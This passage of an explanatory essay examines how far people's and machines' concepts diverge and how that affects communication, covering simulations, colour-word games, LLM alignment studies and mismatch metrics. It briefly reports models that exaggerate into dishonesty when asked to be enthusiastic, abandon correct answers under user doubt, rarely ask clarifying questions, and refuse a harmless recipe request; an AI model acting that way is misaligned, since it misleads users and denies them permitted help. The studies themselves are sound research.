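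Suppose the speaker calls people tall only above 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the hearer doesn't know. She describes one person in ten differently, but the success rate falls only to 57.3%, because near the median Mr X is about equally hard to find whichever word she uses. Grouping heights unhelpfully lowers the success rate much more. Lipman describes another language in which one word covers medium heights and the other covers both extremes. On hearing the word for the extremes, the hearer has to choose at random between the tallest and the shortest person, and he finds Mr X only about 43% of the time.

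Lipman thinks vague words are obviously useful and faults the standard models for leaving out the reason. O'Connor suggests that vagueness is a by-product of efficient learning. The players in her simulations generalise from each state to similar ones. They develop signals quickly, but there is always a stretch between the clear cases where they use both signals. If there are many states and little time, they earn more than players who learn about each state separately. In earlier simulations with just eight states and no reward for near misses, players who learned about each state separately failed to develop a successful system almost 60% of the time.

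Lipman had considered a similar argument about learning. He finds it hard to accept for "tall", because people could look the word up in a dictionary and use a tape measure. He finds it somewhat more appealing for words like "red" and "nice". In a postscript he says two newer theories have made significant progress. In one, by the economists Andreas Blume and Oliver Board, the hearer can't tell whether a speaker chose a word because of the facts or because she didn't know a better one.

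The point about the tape measure applies more to machines than to people. Ann couldn't write down exactly which shades she calls blue, but the maker of an apple sorter knows the machine's cut-off and could print a strip of colours on the crate to show where "red" begins. Some mismatches that people have to tolerate with each other are therefore easy to remove between a person and a machine.

### Simulated speakers with private categories

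Researchers have also built populations of simple programs to find out how similar the programs' categories must be for communication to work. Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto (2008), in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*, simulated 100 players that see objects as points on a scale from 0 to 1. Each player starts with no words and a single category that covers the whole scale.

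In each round, two players see the same few objects. The speaker picks one and, if necessary, divides her categories until one contains that object and none of the others. She says a word for that category, and the hearer guesses which object she means. If he is right, both players delete all their other words for the category. If he is wrong, she points to the object and he adds her word to his list.

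After about 500 rounds per player, the hearers guessed correctly more than 80% of the time in every simulation and more than 90% in most. Yet the players' private categories typically matched by only 60% to 70%. (The measure is stricter than a count of objects. Two players with two categories each, and boundaries at 0.5 and 0.6, would score 82% even though they sort 90% of the scale in the same way.)

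Puglisi and colleagues explain the high success rate by the way words spread. If two players' boundaries differ slightly, an object sometimes falls in the gap between them. The hearer then learns to use the speaker's word for a neighbouring category too, and it may become that category's only name. Over time, several private categories come to share one name. When the researchers compared only the boundaries between categories with different names, the match rose to more than 90%.

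Most of the 30% or 40% mismatch between the players was in fine distinctions that they never expressed. The meanings of their words were close, so the difference they had to communicate across was smaller. This supports the case for partial alignment, because concepts that stayed out of the messages could differ without doing harm. It also supports the view that a small mismatch between words is tolerable, although slightly different categories and ambiguous words still caused some failures. However, the players achieved this close match only through hundreds of rounds in which the speaker pointed out every mistake.

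Without such feedback, categories can be too different for communication. In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) studied how robots could come to share colour words. Their simulated agents saw four colour chips at a time, drawn from a set of 1,269. When ten agents each learned colour categories alone, they became almost perfect at telling the chips apart. But their categories differed by 9 to 10 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical, and Steels and Belpaeme conclude that such categories "diverge too much to support communication". When agents learned categories and words together, the difference fell to between 0.3 and 0.55, and up to 90% of their messages succeeded.

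Similar experience reduced the differences but didn't remove them. Categories extracted from the colours in real photographs, where some colours are much more common than others, varied about half as much as those extracted from evenly distributed colours. Separate populations also developed different categories, even under the same conditions. The difference between populations was about 4 to 6, roughly ten times the difference within each one. So agents can understand others in their own group well and still have categories that differ considerably from those of outsiders.

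These results are about very simple agents. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objects that Steels and Belpaeme's model leaves out much of the variation in how people categorise colours. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, adds that colours are unlike most categories and that language is more than naming objects in view. People also use it to teach one another new categories. We can therefore infer little from the simulations about a reader who has only an explanation and can't see what it describes.

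### How partners adapt to each other

In older experiments on how people settle on names, partners had to talk about things without obvious names, such as the abstract shapes called tangrams. How long they took to understand each other depended on how many different ways people described a shape, and on whether both partners knew the subject, such as New York landmarks, equally well.

Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Shades of confusion*, wanted to measure how much partners' meanings differed before they started communicating. They used colours as messages because the difference between two colours is easy to calculate. In each of 107 pairs, both partners saw the same four words, and the speaker had to indicate one of them by sending a single colour from a set of 88. Some word sets contained words like "lemon", for which most people choose similar colours, while others contained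 words like "fairness", for which they don't. After each guess, the listener learned the right answer and the speaker learned what the listener had chosen. The partners played six rounds with the same words, swapping roles after each.

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Words with widely shared colours | 67% correct | 91% correct |
| Words with variable colours | 54% correct | 78% correct |

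Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Both rates rose by 24 points, so the partners learned a great deal about each other, but the gap of 13 points between the two kinds of word remained. Accuracy also depended on the pair, and was lower when the partners had chosen more distant colours for a word before the game. This result links the size of a mismatch between two people to how often they misunderstand each other, which the study of seals couldn't do.

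After the game, the partners chose more similar colours for the words they had played with, but not for other words. They tended to move towards each other's original choices, but the person who had spoken first moved less. The other person ended up closer to their partner's original colour than to their own.

In a separate experiment, Murthy and colleagues asked 485 people to rate, from "not at all" to "very strongly", how much they expected others to share their colour for a word. The average ratings closely followed the actual level of agreement, with a correlation of 0.88. People knew that "lemon" was a safer word than "fairness", but since they didn't estimate a percentage, the ratings don't show whether they knew how many people would agree. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Marti and colleagues that people expect about two-thirds of others to agree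 with them whatever the question. Knowing which words are risky may be enough for a speaker deciding where to add a detail, or a hearer deciding when to ask a question.

People in the experiment learned the right answer every time, an advantage they often lack in conversation. Usually people have to notice a misunderstanding before they can repair it, as the man did when he asked who "evaluates" a property.

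Bob learns that something is wrong when he has checked all the books he calls blue and hasn't found the right one. If Ann weren't at lunch, he could then phone her and ask exactly where it is. In the unlucky case, he would search 300 books instead of 650, and his average would fall from 200 to 165.

### Four conditions

These mechanisms depend on four conditions, though not every mechanism needs them all.

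- The extensions must overlap a great deal. A word is of some use to Bob as soon as p is greater than B/N, but he will rarely be misled only if p is close to 1.
- Near misses must be cheap, and most of the mismatch must consist of near misses. Otherwise it is no help that two people agree about most things, and looking at borderline cases next can make matters worse.
- The context must exclude rivals, meaning other things that the hearer could take the speaker to mean. Both simulations made this easy by keeping the objects in a scene well apart. Traffic lights work in the same way. Parikh notes that "red" and "green" are both vague, but drivers can still follow the rule to stop at one and go at the other.
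- The hearer must have a chance to repair a misunderstanding, which requires both a sign that something is wrong and someone to ask. Whether language models offer this is a separate question.

Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. Suppose Bob still calls 300 books blue, but the probability that Ann's book is among them is only 0.5. If he can't reach her, he expects to look at 400 books, twice as many as before. If he can phone her after searching the 300, he expects to look at 225, compared with 165 before. Readers of a printed explanation can't ask the writer questions, so it can tolerate less mismatch than a conversation about the same subject.

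## Whether machine concepts differ from ours as other people's do

Premise 3 is that the mismatches between a person and a machine resemble those between two people. It combines three separate questions: how large the mismatches are, where they occur, and whether the person and the machine can find and repair them. For example, a machine might have fewer mismatches with someone than another person does, but in places where nobody expects them.

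We have some reason to expect machine concepts to differ from ours more than other people's do. Kim's talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023) gives the example of the Korean word "jeong", a feeling between liking and love that takes time to grow. Explaining it to a foreigner means explaining a good deal of Korean culture. But a Korean and a foreigner both have families and want to survive, and Kim points out that people and machines don't share even that. On the other hand, language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which should make their concepts more like ours.

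### How large the mismatches are

Much of the evidence for similarity comes from the odd-one-out task, in which someone sees three things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and picks the one that fits least well with the others. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million such judgments, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, about 1,854 objects. For people and for each model, they built a map that places every object on 66 scales, such as how strongly it relates to animals. The models' maps closely matched the human one.

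Models also name things much as people do. People usually call a beagle a "dog", although "animal" and "beagle" are equally correct. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested two models that describe pictures and found that they used these middle-level names differently for living and non-living things, as people do. When prompted to answer as experts, the models shifted their choice of names in the same direction as human experts do.

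The largest comparison of categories is less favourable. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used data from classic 1970s psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They took the lists of numbers that represent these words inside more than 40 language models, sorted the lists into groups by computer, and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at whichever internal layer matched best. BERT-large, a much smaller and older model than most of the others, reached 0.60.

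Agreement was weaker on which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's concept of a bird had the same structure, its representation of "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between a member's closeness to its category and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The highest correlations were roughly 0.4, for BERT and some other models designed to represent text.

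Typical members matter because listeners rely on them. In the earlier example with two words for apple colour, the best guess on hearing "red" was 0.75, the middle of the red half of the scale. Suppose a listener agrees with the speaker about every label but thinks of a typical red apple as 0.95. The average loss for red apples then rises by (0.95 − 0.75)², or 0.04. The average loss for all apples nearly doubles, from 0.021 to 0.041. Two agents can therefore agree on exactly which things a word applies to and still communicate worse than they could.

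However, Shani and colleagues measured representations inside the models rather than asking them questions. A model might correctly answer that a robin is a typical bird even if its representations of "robin" and "bird" aren't especially close. The study also had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose internal representations are not public. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which tested models on Italian words, reports that earlier studies found a moderate correlation with human typicality. In its own test, models were better at identifying the more typical of two examples when people showed a clearer preference for one of them, as one would expect of another person.

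None of these figures directly measures whether a machine differs from one person more than a second person does, which is the question in premise 3. They compare machines with the combined judgments of many people. Even *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which collected 35,000 similarity judgments from each of 77 models, compared them with a map built from existing human data.

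A machine could do better than a second person on this test. In the study by Marti and colleagues, 56% of people thought a seal was more like a penguin than a whale. A machine that always chose the penguin would agree with a random person 56% of the time, whereas two random people would agree only 51% of the time. In general, if a share p of people give the more popular answer, a machine that always gives that answer agrees with a random person with probability p. Two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lower whenever p is between ½ and 1. A model that has learned the most common usage from millions of writers could therefore agree with most people more often than they agree with one another.

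Training can also reduce the mismatches that remain. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) used the 66 human scales to train models that handle both text and images. The models' similarity judgments moved closer to people's, and the models remained competitive on standard tests. The size of the mismatches therefore gives little reason to reject premise 3 for everyday objects.

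### Where the mismatches lie

The best-known evidence of mismatches in unexpected places concerns words for style and tone. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) studied how a model's writing changes when a word such as "enthusiastic" is added to a request, and compared that change with what people expect.

The method first has the model write an enthusiastic article, for example about cats. It then calculates how to change the model's internal representation of the plain request, "write an article about cats", to make the enthusiastic article more likely. The direction of this change is a list of numbers, the gradient of log p(o | x) with respect to the representation of x, where x is the plain request and o is the enthusiastic article. Averaging the gradient over 100 requests gives a direction for "enthusiastic"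 in general. If the direction for "dishonest" is almost the same, the two words probably have similar effects on the model.

Next, the researchers had three people judge each of 1,260 pairs of words for which the model's directions were especially similar or dissimilar. The judges said, for instance, whether they would expect a request for enthusiastic text to make it more dishonest. The method looks for disagreements between these judgments and the model's directions. If the model's directions for two words are similar but all three people would find the effect surprising, the method predicts an unexpected side effect. It can also predict that a word will have too little effect, as when a request for a "thorough" text doesn't make it more detailed.

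Finally, the researchers tested the predictions on texts that the models wrote with and without the word in their instructions. GPT-4 judged which version was, for example, more dishonest. Llama 3 8B's texts were judged more dishonest 97% of the time when it was told to be enthusiastic, and more inaccurate 100% of the time when it was told to be humorous. Mistral 7B's were judged more disrespectful 98% of the time when it was told to be witty. In a check of GPT-4's judgments, it agreed with human judges 97% of the time when the humans were unanimous.

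The 97% means that the enthusiastic version was nearly always more dishonest than the plain one, though possibly only slightly. In one example, the plain article about the James Webb Space Telescope opened with general facts, while the enthusiastic one promised to blow the reader's mind and announced water vapour in Mars's atmosphere as a possible sign of life.

The method searches for bad cases, so its results don't show how common they are. For comparison, the researchers tested pairs chosen without the model's internal directions, using only another language model's predictions of which effects people would find surprising. For Llama 3, 7% of these pairs showed the effect at least 90% of the time, compared with 40% of the pairs that the full method found using the same predictions. The 7% applies only to surprising pairs, not to everything people ask a model to do.

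Both models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and are now long out of date. No one appears to have published a replication on 2026 models. Larger models might make fewer such mistakes, or make ones that are harder to spot.

Jones and colleagues also did not ask people to write the same texts, so the study lacks a comparison that premise 3 needs. An advertising writer told to be enthusiastic about a telescope might exaggerate too, and GPT-4 might judge the result more dishonest than a plain description. Some of these mismatches could therefore reflect a difference between what people expect and what any writer does, human or machine. They would still mislead a user who trusts the article, but they wouldn't show that machines are worse than people.

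In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring how common side effects are, because they sampled requests evenly instead of searching for bad ones. They had models rewrite texts to change three of four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A typical request might be to make a text much longer, slightly harder to read and less formal. They measured the properties with fixed formulas, so they didn't need a judge.

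Researchers scored how much of the change to a text was in directions other than the requested one, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Llama 3.3 70B had a median score of 0.72 over 2,048 requests. At that score, a text has moved about as far off course as in the requested direction, which by Pythagoras' theorem is √(1 − 0.72²), or about 0.69. Moving off course includes changing the requested properties in the wrong proportions, such as making a text slightly longer and much more formal when the user asked for much longer and slightly more formal. The score therefore doesn't mean that half of the change affected properties the user never mentioned.

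Many of the side effects were easy to understand. When Chang and colleagues asked the model to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, it also made the text more formal. It had more trouble making text harder but less formal than increasing both properties. Difficult texts tend to be formal, and a human editor might make the same change, so this looks like the kind of mismatch people have with each other. GPT-4.1 and the other models in the study showed similar patterns, though newer models have since replaced them.

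Asking a machine what it means by a word might not reveal the unexpected mismatches, though this test usually works with people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that it works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write haikus with an extra syllable. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can use the concept. A machine could misunderstand a concept in a way no person does, and a test designed for people might not detect that.

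"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But when they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of it, and misclassified examples about 27% of the time (reported as 0.55 on a scale where guessing would score 1). GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

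This is strong evidence that those models could state a meaning without applying it reliably, but weaker evidence that they differed from people, because Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who define a concept correctly can also use it. That assumption is plausible for haiku but less plausible for psychological biases, where the examples were posts from an online forum and experts had to provide the right answers. A student can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to notice it in someone's account of a family argument. The seven models are also several generations old.

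Image classifiers provide clearer cases, because their mistakes can depend on features unrelated to the concept. Rane and colleagues mention a system that learned to associate the label "wolf" with snow in the background of wolf pictures. A person might mistake a husky for a wolf, but wouldn't mistake a snowy field for one. Van Deemter's method of trying borderline cases next would not help someone searching through the pictures that such a system labels as wolves.

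### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need new words to communicate. They divide concepts into those that only people have, those that only machines have and those that both seem to share, and they expect even the shared ones to differ on close inspection. For example, researchers found a unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit represents sentiment as they understand it. A new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind them that it may not.

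The argument for new words starts from the premise that human and machine concepts differ, with little evidence on how large the difference is. Marconato and colleagues could accept that every shared concept differs slightly and still say that most of the differences are too small to need a new word. The argument is strongest where the difference is large or where nobody has measured it.

To show how this could work, Hewitt and colleagues added words to Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each new word, they trained only its list, using pairs of responses in which one had the desired quality and the other didn't. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaves exactly as before when the new words are absent.

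One new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Gemma never met the length requirement with "ensure", but met it much more often with the new word. Another new word, meant to make answers more varied, was tested by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the new word, its guesses were much more varied and its chances greatly improved.

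These two results show better control, but they do not necessarily show that Gemma had misunderstood the original words. The new word got it to write a long answer, so it was evidently able to. Perhaps it understood "at least 600 words" well enough but had a strong tendency to write short answers.

A third word was meant to convey one of the machine's concepts to people. The researchers trained it on the responses that Gemma rated best, so that it would stand for Gemma's own idea of a good response. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. Asking for "extremely not good" responses lowered the average to 3.2 and led Gemma to refuse a request for a tiramisu recipe. The difference is modest, but it suggests what Gemma rates highly. Rich, effusive language scored well, and refusals often scored worst.

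A follow-up study tested whether a model can explain a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a small Gemma model new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, incorrect or very short ones. On average, each word moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual level to the level in the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma to describe what the words meant and had another model summarise its answers. To check a summary, they put it into the request in place of the new word. The summaries produced 83% of the change on average.

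This is a better test than judging whether a definition sounds right, because it checks whether the definition has the same effect as the word. Gemma offered "lack" as an odd synonym for the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average response length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median length from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never learned the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

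However, "a lack answer" isn't normal English, and a person asked for one might also guess that something should be missing from the answer. It would be useful to know how many people would write less. Still, few users would predict that two different models would interpret the phrase this way, so it is a plausible example of a mismatch in an unexpected place.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim defend new words against the objection that a long description in existing words can explain any new concept. They argue that people would find it tiresome to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one, and that short words are easier to combine. They also disagree that differences between machine and human concepts will disappear as models improve. They expect these differences to grow once machines surpass people, because the machines will then have useful concepts that people lack.

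Research on chess offers some support for this, but also shows that people can learn such concepts without new words. In her talk, Kim describes how she and her colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They discarded the 96% that another program couldn't learn. Then they showed positions illustrating the remaining concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four grandmasters. All four afterwards did better on new positions, although they didn't learn every concept. One of AlphaZero's strategies was to give up its queen for two less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage.

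New words also have drawbacks. Each reader has to learn them, and models can handle unfamiliar ones poorly. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that machine translation quality fell by nearly half, on average, when a recently invented word replaced a near-synonym in a sentence. The strip of colours on the crate would probably help an apple sorter more than a new word for the machine's "red".

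### Whether people and machines can repair misunderstandings

People tolerate mismatches partly because they can ask what someone meant. Chatbots can ask too, but often don't. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models nearly always answered without asking for clarification, which they requested in at most about 5% of cases. They asked even less often when also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

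When Su and Cardie instead asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. The researchers conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without acting on it. But most models were worse at recognising clear questions and called many of them ambiguous too. A model that calls nearly everything ambiguous will identify most of the ambiguous questions even if it can't tell them from clear ones. The instructions also asked the models to answer the questions, which probably discouraged them from asking their own. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-4.1, so current models may behave differently.

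Other studies suggest that people do better. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) summarizes research showing that language models are much less likely than people to work to establish mutual understanding, for example by objecting to a faulty question. They often respond as if they shared the necessary background with the user, and leave it to the user to start a repair. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) cites research in which models sometimes had the opposite problem. They asked more clarifying questions than people and kept asking more as the conversation went on, whereas people usually give up after one or two attempts.

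Their own experiment tested what happens when the user starts the repair. They gave five models 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't. The models solved 85% to 98% of the solvable problems but responded appropriately to only 18% to 45% of the unsolvable ones. They then continued each conversation in three ways: asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the model was sure of its particular answer, and suggesting 36, which was never correct.

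| Model | Corrected a wrong response to an unsolvable problem | Kept a correct answer to a solvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 5–10% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34–46%, but 13% when the user suggested 36 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 45–52% | 57–69% |

A good partner in a repair would score highly in both columns. GPT-4o rarely gave up a correct answer, but it also rarely corrected a wrong one. DeepSeek corrected about half of its mistakes but also abandoned many correct answers, so a user couldn't tell whether a changed answer was better. Claude came closest to changing its answer only when it should, but it corrected its mistakes much less often when given a misleading suggestion.

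The problems were about arithmetic, so the experiment didn't test differences in what words mean. It does show that expressing doubt is an unreliable way for a user to get a correction from these models. The instructions may have contributed by telling the models to put their final answer in a box, which encourages them to give one. Lachenmaier and colleagues estimate that Claude mentioned a problem with the question in about 70% of its wrong responses to unsolvable problems, so a careful reader could often have noticed the warning.

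Some newer models still misread users. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compares what users were actually thinking with what models inferred from the conversation. In one case, a user was worried about licensing, but GPT-5.4 inferred that the question was about some switches it had just explained. In another, a user was frustrated because a reply had done more than they wanted, but Gemini 3.1 Pro interpreted the user's response as approval. These cases were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often models make such mistakes. The second error is particularly bad for repair because the model mistook a sign of trouble for approval.

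### Which conditions hold for current systems

Differences between people's concepts tend to be harmless when the concepts apply to mostly the same things, most disagreements are near misses with minor consequences, the context rules out other meanings, and the listener can repair misunderstandings. Fixed concept-based models and conversational models meet these conditions to different degrees.

A fixed model, such as the apple sorter, can easily meet the condition on overlap. Its maker can check this by having people label a sample of apples and comparing their labels with the sorter's. The context also helps, because the sorter uses only a few words and always applies them to the apple in front of it. However, training with only yes-or-no labels doesn't ensure that the sorter's mistakes will be near misses, because it penalizes the model no more for calling a green apple with a sticker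 "red" than for calling a pinkish one "red".

Readers also can't ask a fixed model what it meant. They can override a concept value, but only if they notice that it is wrong. The model's meanings do stay the same from day to day, so a grocer who keeps opening the crates can gradually learn what the sorter labels red, as Murthy and colleagues' participants learned about their partners. She can do this only because she sees the apples. A patient who reads an explanation of a diagnosis usually has no such feedback. An update to the model can also make what a reader has learned out of date.

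Conversational models probably overlap well with people on everyday objects. The evidence is much weaker for words such as "enthusiastic" and "good", which people often use to instruct them. Some of their mismatches are slight, like making a difficult text more formal, but others occur where users wouldn't think to look. The context also often leaves several meanings open. The ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test had more than four interpretations each on average.

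In principle, users can clear up misunderstandings with a conversational model, unlike a fixed one, by asking what it meant and explaining what they wanted. In the experiments so far, though, the user usually had to notice the problem first, and the model's response to a correction was unreliable. People therefore can't yet count on conversational models to resolve misunderstandings as they would on a cooperative person.

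Premise 3 is therefore plausible for ordinary categories but unproven in general. Its main weakness is that two agents can agree on almost everything and still disagree where neither expects it.

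## Measuring a mismatch and its effect on communication

According to premise 4, people can measure both the size of a mismatch and its effect on communication. The size seems easy to measure for a word that either applies or doesn't. In the opening example, the person and the machine classified 60 of 1,000 apples differently, a mismatch of 6%.

Two other common measures use the same counts. The overlap is the number of apples that both call red, divided by the number that at least one of them calls red. Here it is 380/440, or 0.86. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two people who sort the same things, corrects for agreement by chance. The person and the machine agree on 94% of the apples. But if one called 40% of apples red at random and the other 42%, they would still agree on 0.40 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.58, or 51.6%. Kappa is the share of the gap between that figure and perfect agreement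 that they have closed:

κ = (0.940 − 0.516)/(1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.88.

The simple percentage can mislead when a word is rare. Suppose the person calls 10 of the 1,000 apples bruised and the machine never uses the word. They disagree about only 1% of the apples, but the overlap and kappa are both 0 because the machine missed every apple the person called bruised.

### The same mismatch in a different batch

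Suppose 100 of the 1,000 apples are a yellow variety with a pink cheek, and all 60 disputed apples are among them. If the next crate contains only these 100 apples, the person and the machine will disagree on 60% of it. If the crate instead contains the original 1,000 apples and 9,000 plainly green ones, they will disagree on 0.6% of it.

| | Original 1,000 | Only the 100 pink-cheeked apples | Original plus 9,000 green apples |
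|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 6% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Overlap | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | −0.15 | 0.92 |

Kappa is negative for the pink-cheeked apples because random labels with the same totals would agree more often. But neither the person nor the machine has changed what it means by "red". The degree of mismatch always depends on the set of cases as well as on the two agents, so a figure is of little use without a description of the cases. The overlap excludes apples that neither agent calls red, so green apples don't affect it, but it still changes with the share of pink-cheeked apples.

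Reporting the disagreement rate separately for each type of case makes it possible to estimate the overall rate when the mix of cases changes. If the rate is 60% for pink-cheeked apples and 0% for all others, and next year's harvest is 30% pink-cheeked, the expected disagreement is 0.30 × 60%, or 18%. This works only if the rate for each type stays the same, and it gives no rate for untested types. Barbiero and colleagues point out the same limit for explanations, where a user and a model that reach the same results on the training examples may still disagree on new ones. The mix can also change within a single harvest, for example when a buyer picks apples by the machine's labels.

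### Scores for graded concepts

Marconato and colleagues suggest several existing scores for testing D1 and D2 when concepts have values between 0 and 1. D1 requires a machine concept to depend on only one human concept. D2 requires the machine concept's average value to always rise or always fall as that human concept increases.

Linear DCI tests D1 and D2 together. It fits a linear formula that predicts the person's values from the machine's, then checks whether the predictions are accurate and whether each machine concept helps predict only one human concept. A perfect score implies that both conditions hold. A low score doesn't imply that either fails, because the relationship between the two sets of values may be curved. For example, a machine whose "red" is the tenth power of redness, r¹⁰, satisfies both conditions, but if redness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a linear formula using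 the machine's values explains only 44% of the variance in redness.

Marconato and colleagues prefer to measure D1 and D2 separately. For D1 they suggest the interventional robustness score, which measures how far the machine's concept moves when one human concept is held fixed and the others change. The score is based on what they call an "average worst case", which is the furthest that changing an apple's size can move the machine's "red" at each level of redness, averaged over all levels. This requires changing the apple's size without changing its colour, which is easy in computer-generated pictures, but with real apples someone has to find large and small ones of the same redness.

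For D2 they suggest a rank correlation between distances. It tests whether pairs of redness values that are further apart for the person are also further apart for the machine. This exposes a machine that computes "red" as 4r(1 − r), because 0.2 and 0.8 are far apart for the person but get the same value from the machine. However, the score is also lowered by r², which satisfies D2, because r² rises by 0.25 between redness 0 and 0.5 but by 0.64 over the shorter step from 0.6 to 1. Ranking the values themselves, rather than the distances, would avoid this problem. Either version uses the machine's average values, so it also misses random errors.

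Even accurate scores for D1 and D2 don't show how often two agents will use a word differently. In the three formulas for "red" from the earlier discussion of perfect alignment, suppose that redness r and size s are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the person and the machine each call an apple red when their formula gives 0.5 or more.

| Machine's "red" | Disturbance from size | Variation in redness that a straight line recovers | Apples labelled differently |
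|---|---|---|---|
| r² | 0 | 94% | 21% |
| 0.8r + 0.2s | 0.1 | 94% | 6% |
| 4r(1 − r) | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The machine r² satisfies both conditions, but it labels more than three times as many apples differently from humans as the machine that mixes in size, which fails D1. A reader who sees only the word would therefore be better off with the machine that mixes in size.

Marconato and colleagues (2023) admit that no existing score suits human concepts that depend on one another. For instance, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a machine that tracks both temperature and colour correctly should show two changes. A score that allows only one reading to change would penalize the machine for this. This is a serious gap because most everyday concepts are connected in some such way. Marconato and colleagues state that people can measure a mismatch, but they leave a method for the most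 realistic cases to future work.

### Comparing predictions instead of readings

Another approach is to compare what two agents expect to happen when something changes. In an earlier example, a machine's concepts of temperature and colour both matched the person's, but its model contained no link between them. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) provides a way to measure how inaccurate such a model is.

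They start with two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one simple, and a rule for translating states of the detailed model into states of the simple one. In their main example, the detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific. The simple model has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. Suppose the wind changes. One way to predict the result is to run the detailed model and translate its answer. The other is to translate the change in the wind first, then run the simple model. The error is the distance between the two answers:

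error = d(translate(detailed(u, a)), simple(translate(u), translate(a))).

Here a is the change, called an intervention, and u is the background circumstances. The simple model is an approximate abstraction with error α if this distance is at most α for every permitted intervention in all circumstances. If α is 0, the two models always agree after translation.

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of the distance d to the user because it depends on the application. A researcher who doesn't care about height can give errors in height a weight of zero, while another gives them full weight. The two can therefore measure different mismatches between the same pair of models, even before either sets a tolerance.

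Anyone measuring a mismatch also has to choose how to combine the errors. The definition above uses the largest error. If the probabilities of different circumstances are known, another option is to use the average error, or the probability that the error is at least β, a level considered serious. The choice can change which of two models has the smaller mismatch. Suppose model A is exactly right in 99 of 100 equally likely circumstances and wrong by 0.8 in the other, while model B is wrong by 0.05 in all of them. Model A has the larger maximum error, 0.8 against 0.05, but the smaller average error, 0.008 against 0.05.

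| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Average error | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Chance of an error of at least 0.5 | 1% | 0 |

Model A's average error is one-sixth of the other model's, but its largest error is 16 times as large. The average is a reasonable guide for someone who makes many similar decisions and can recover from a bad one. The largest error matters more if one bad decision would be a disaster, or if the rare circumstance might become common.

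But the worst case can also be too strict. Beckers and colleagues use the example of setting a room to 70°F. In theory, someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a model of only the average temperature would then predict the effects badly. A heater with a fan will almost never produce that result. They therefore define another version of the error, which averages over the likely ways of carrying out each intervention and then takes the largest of these averages.

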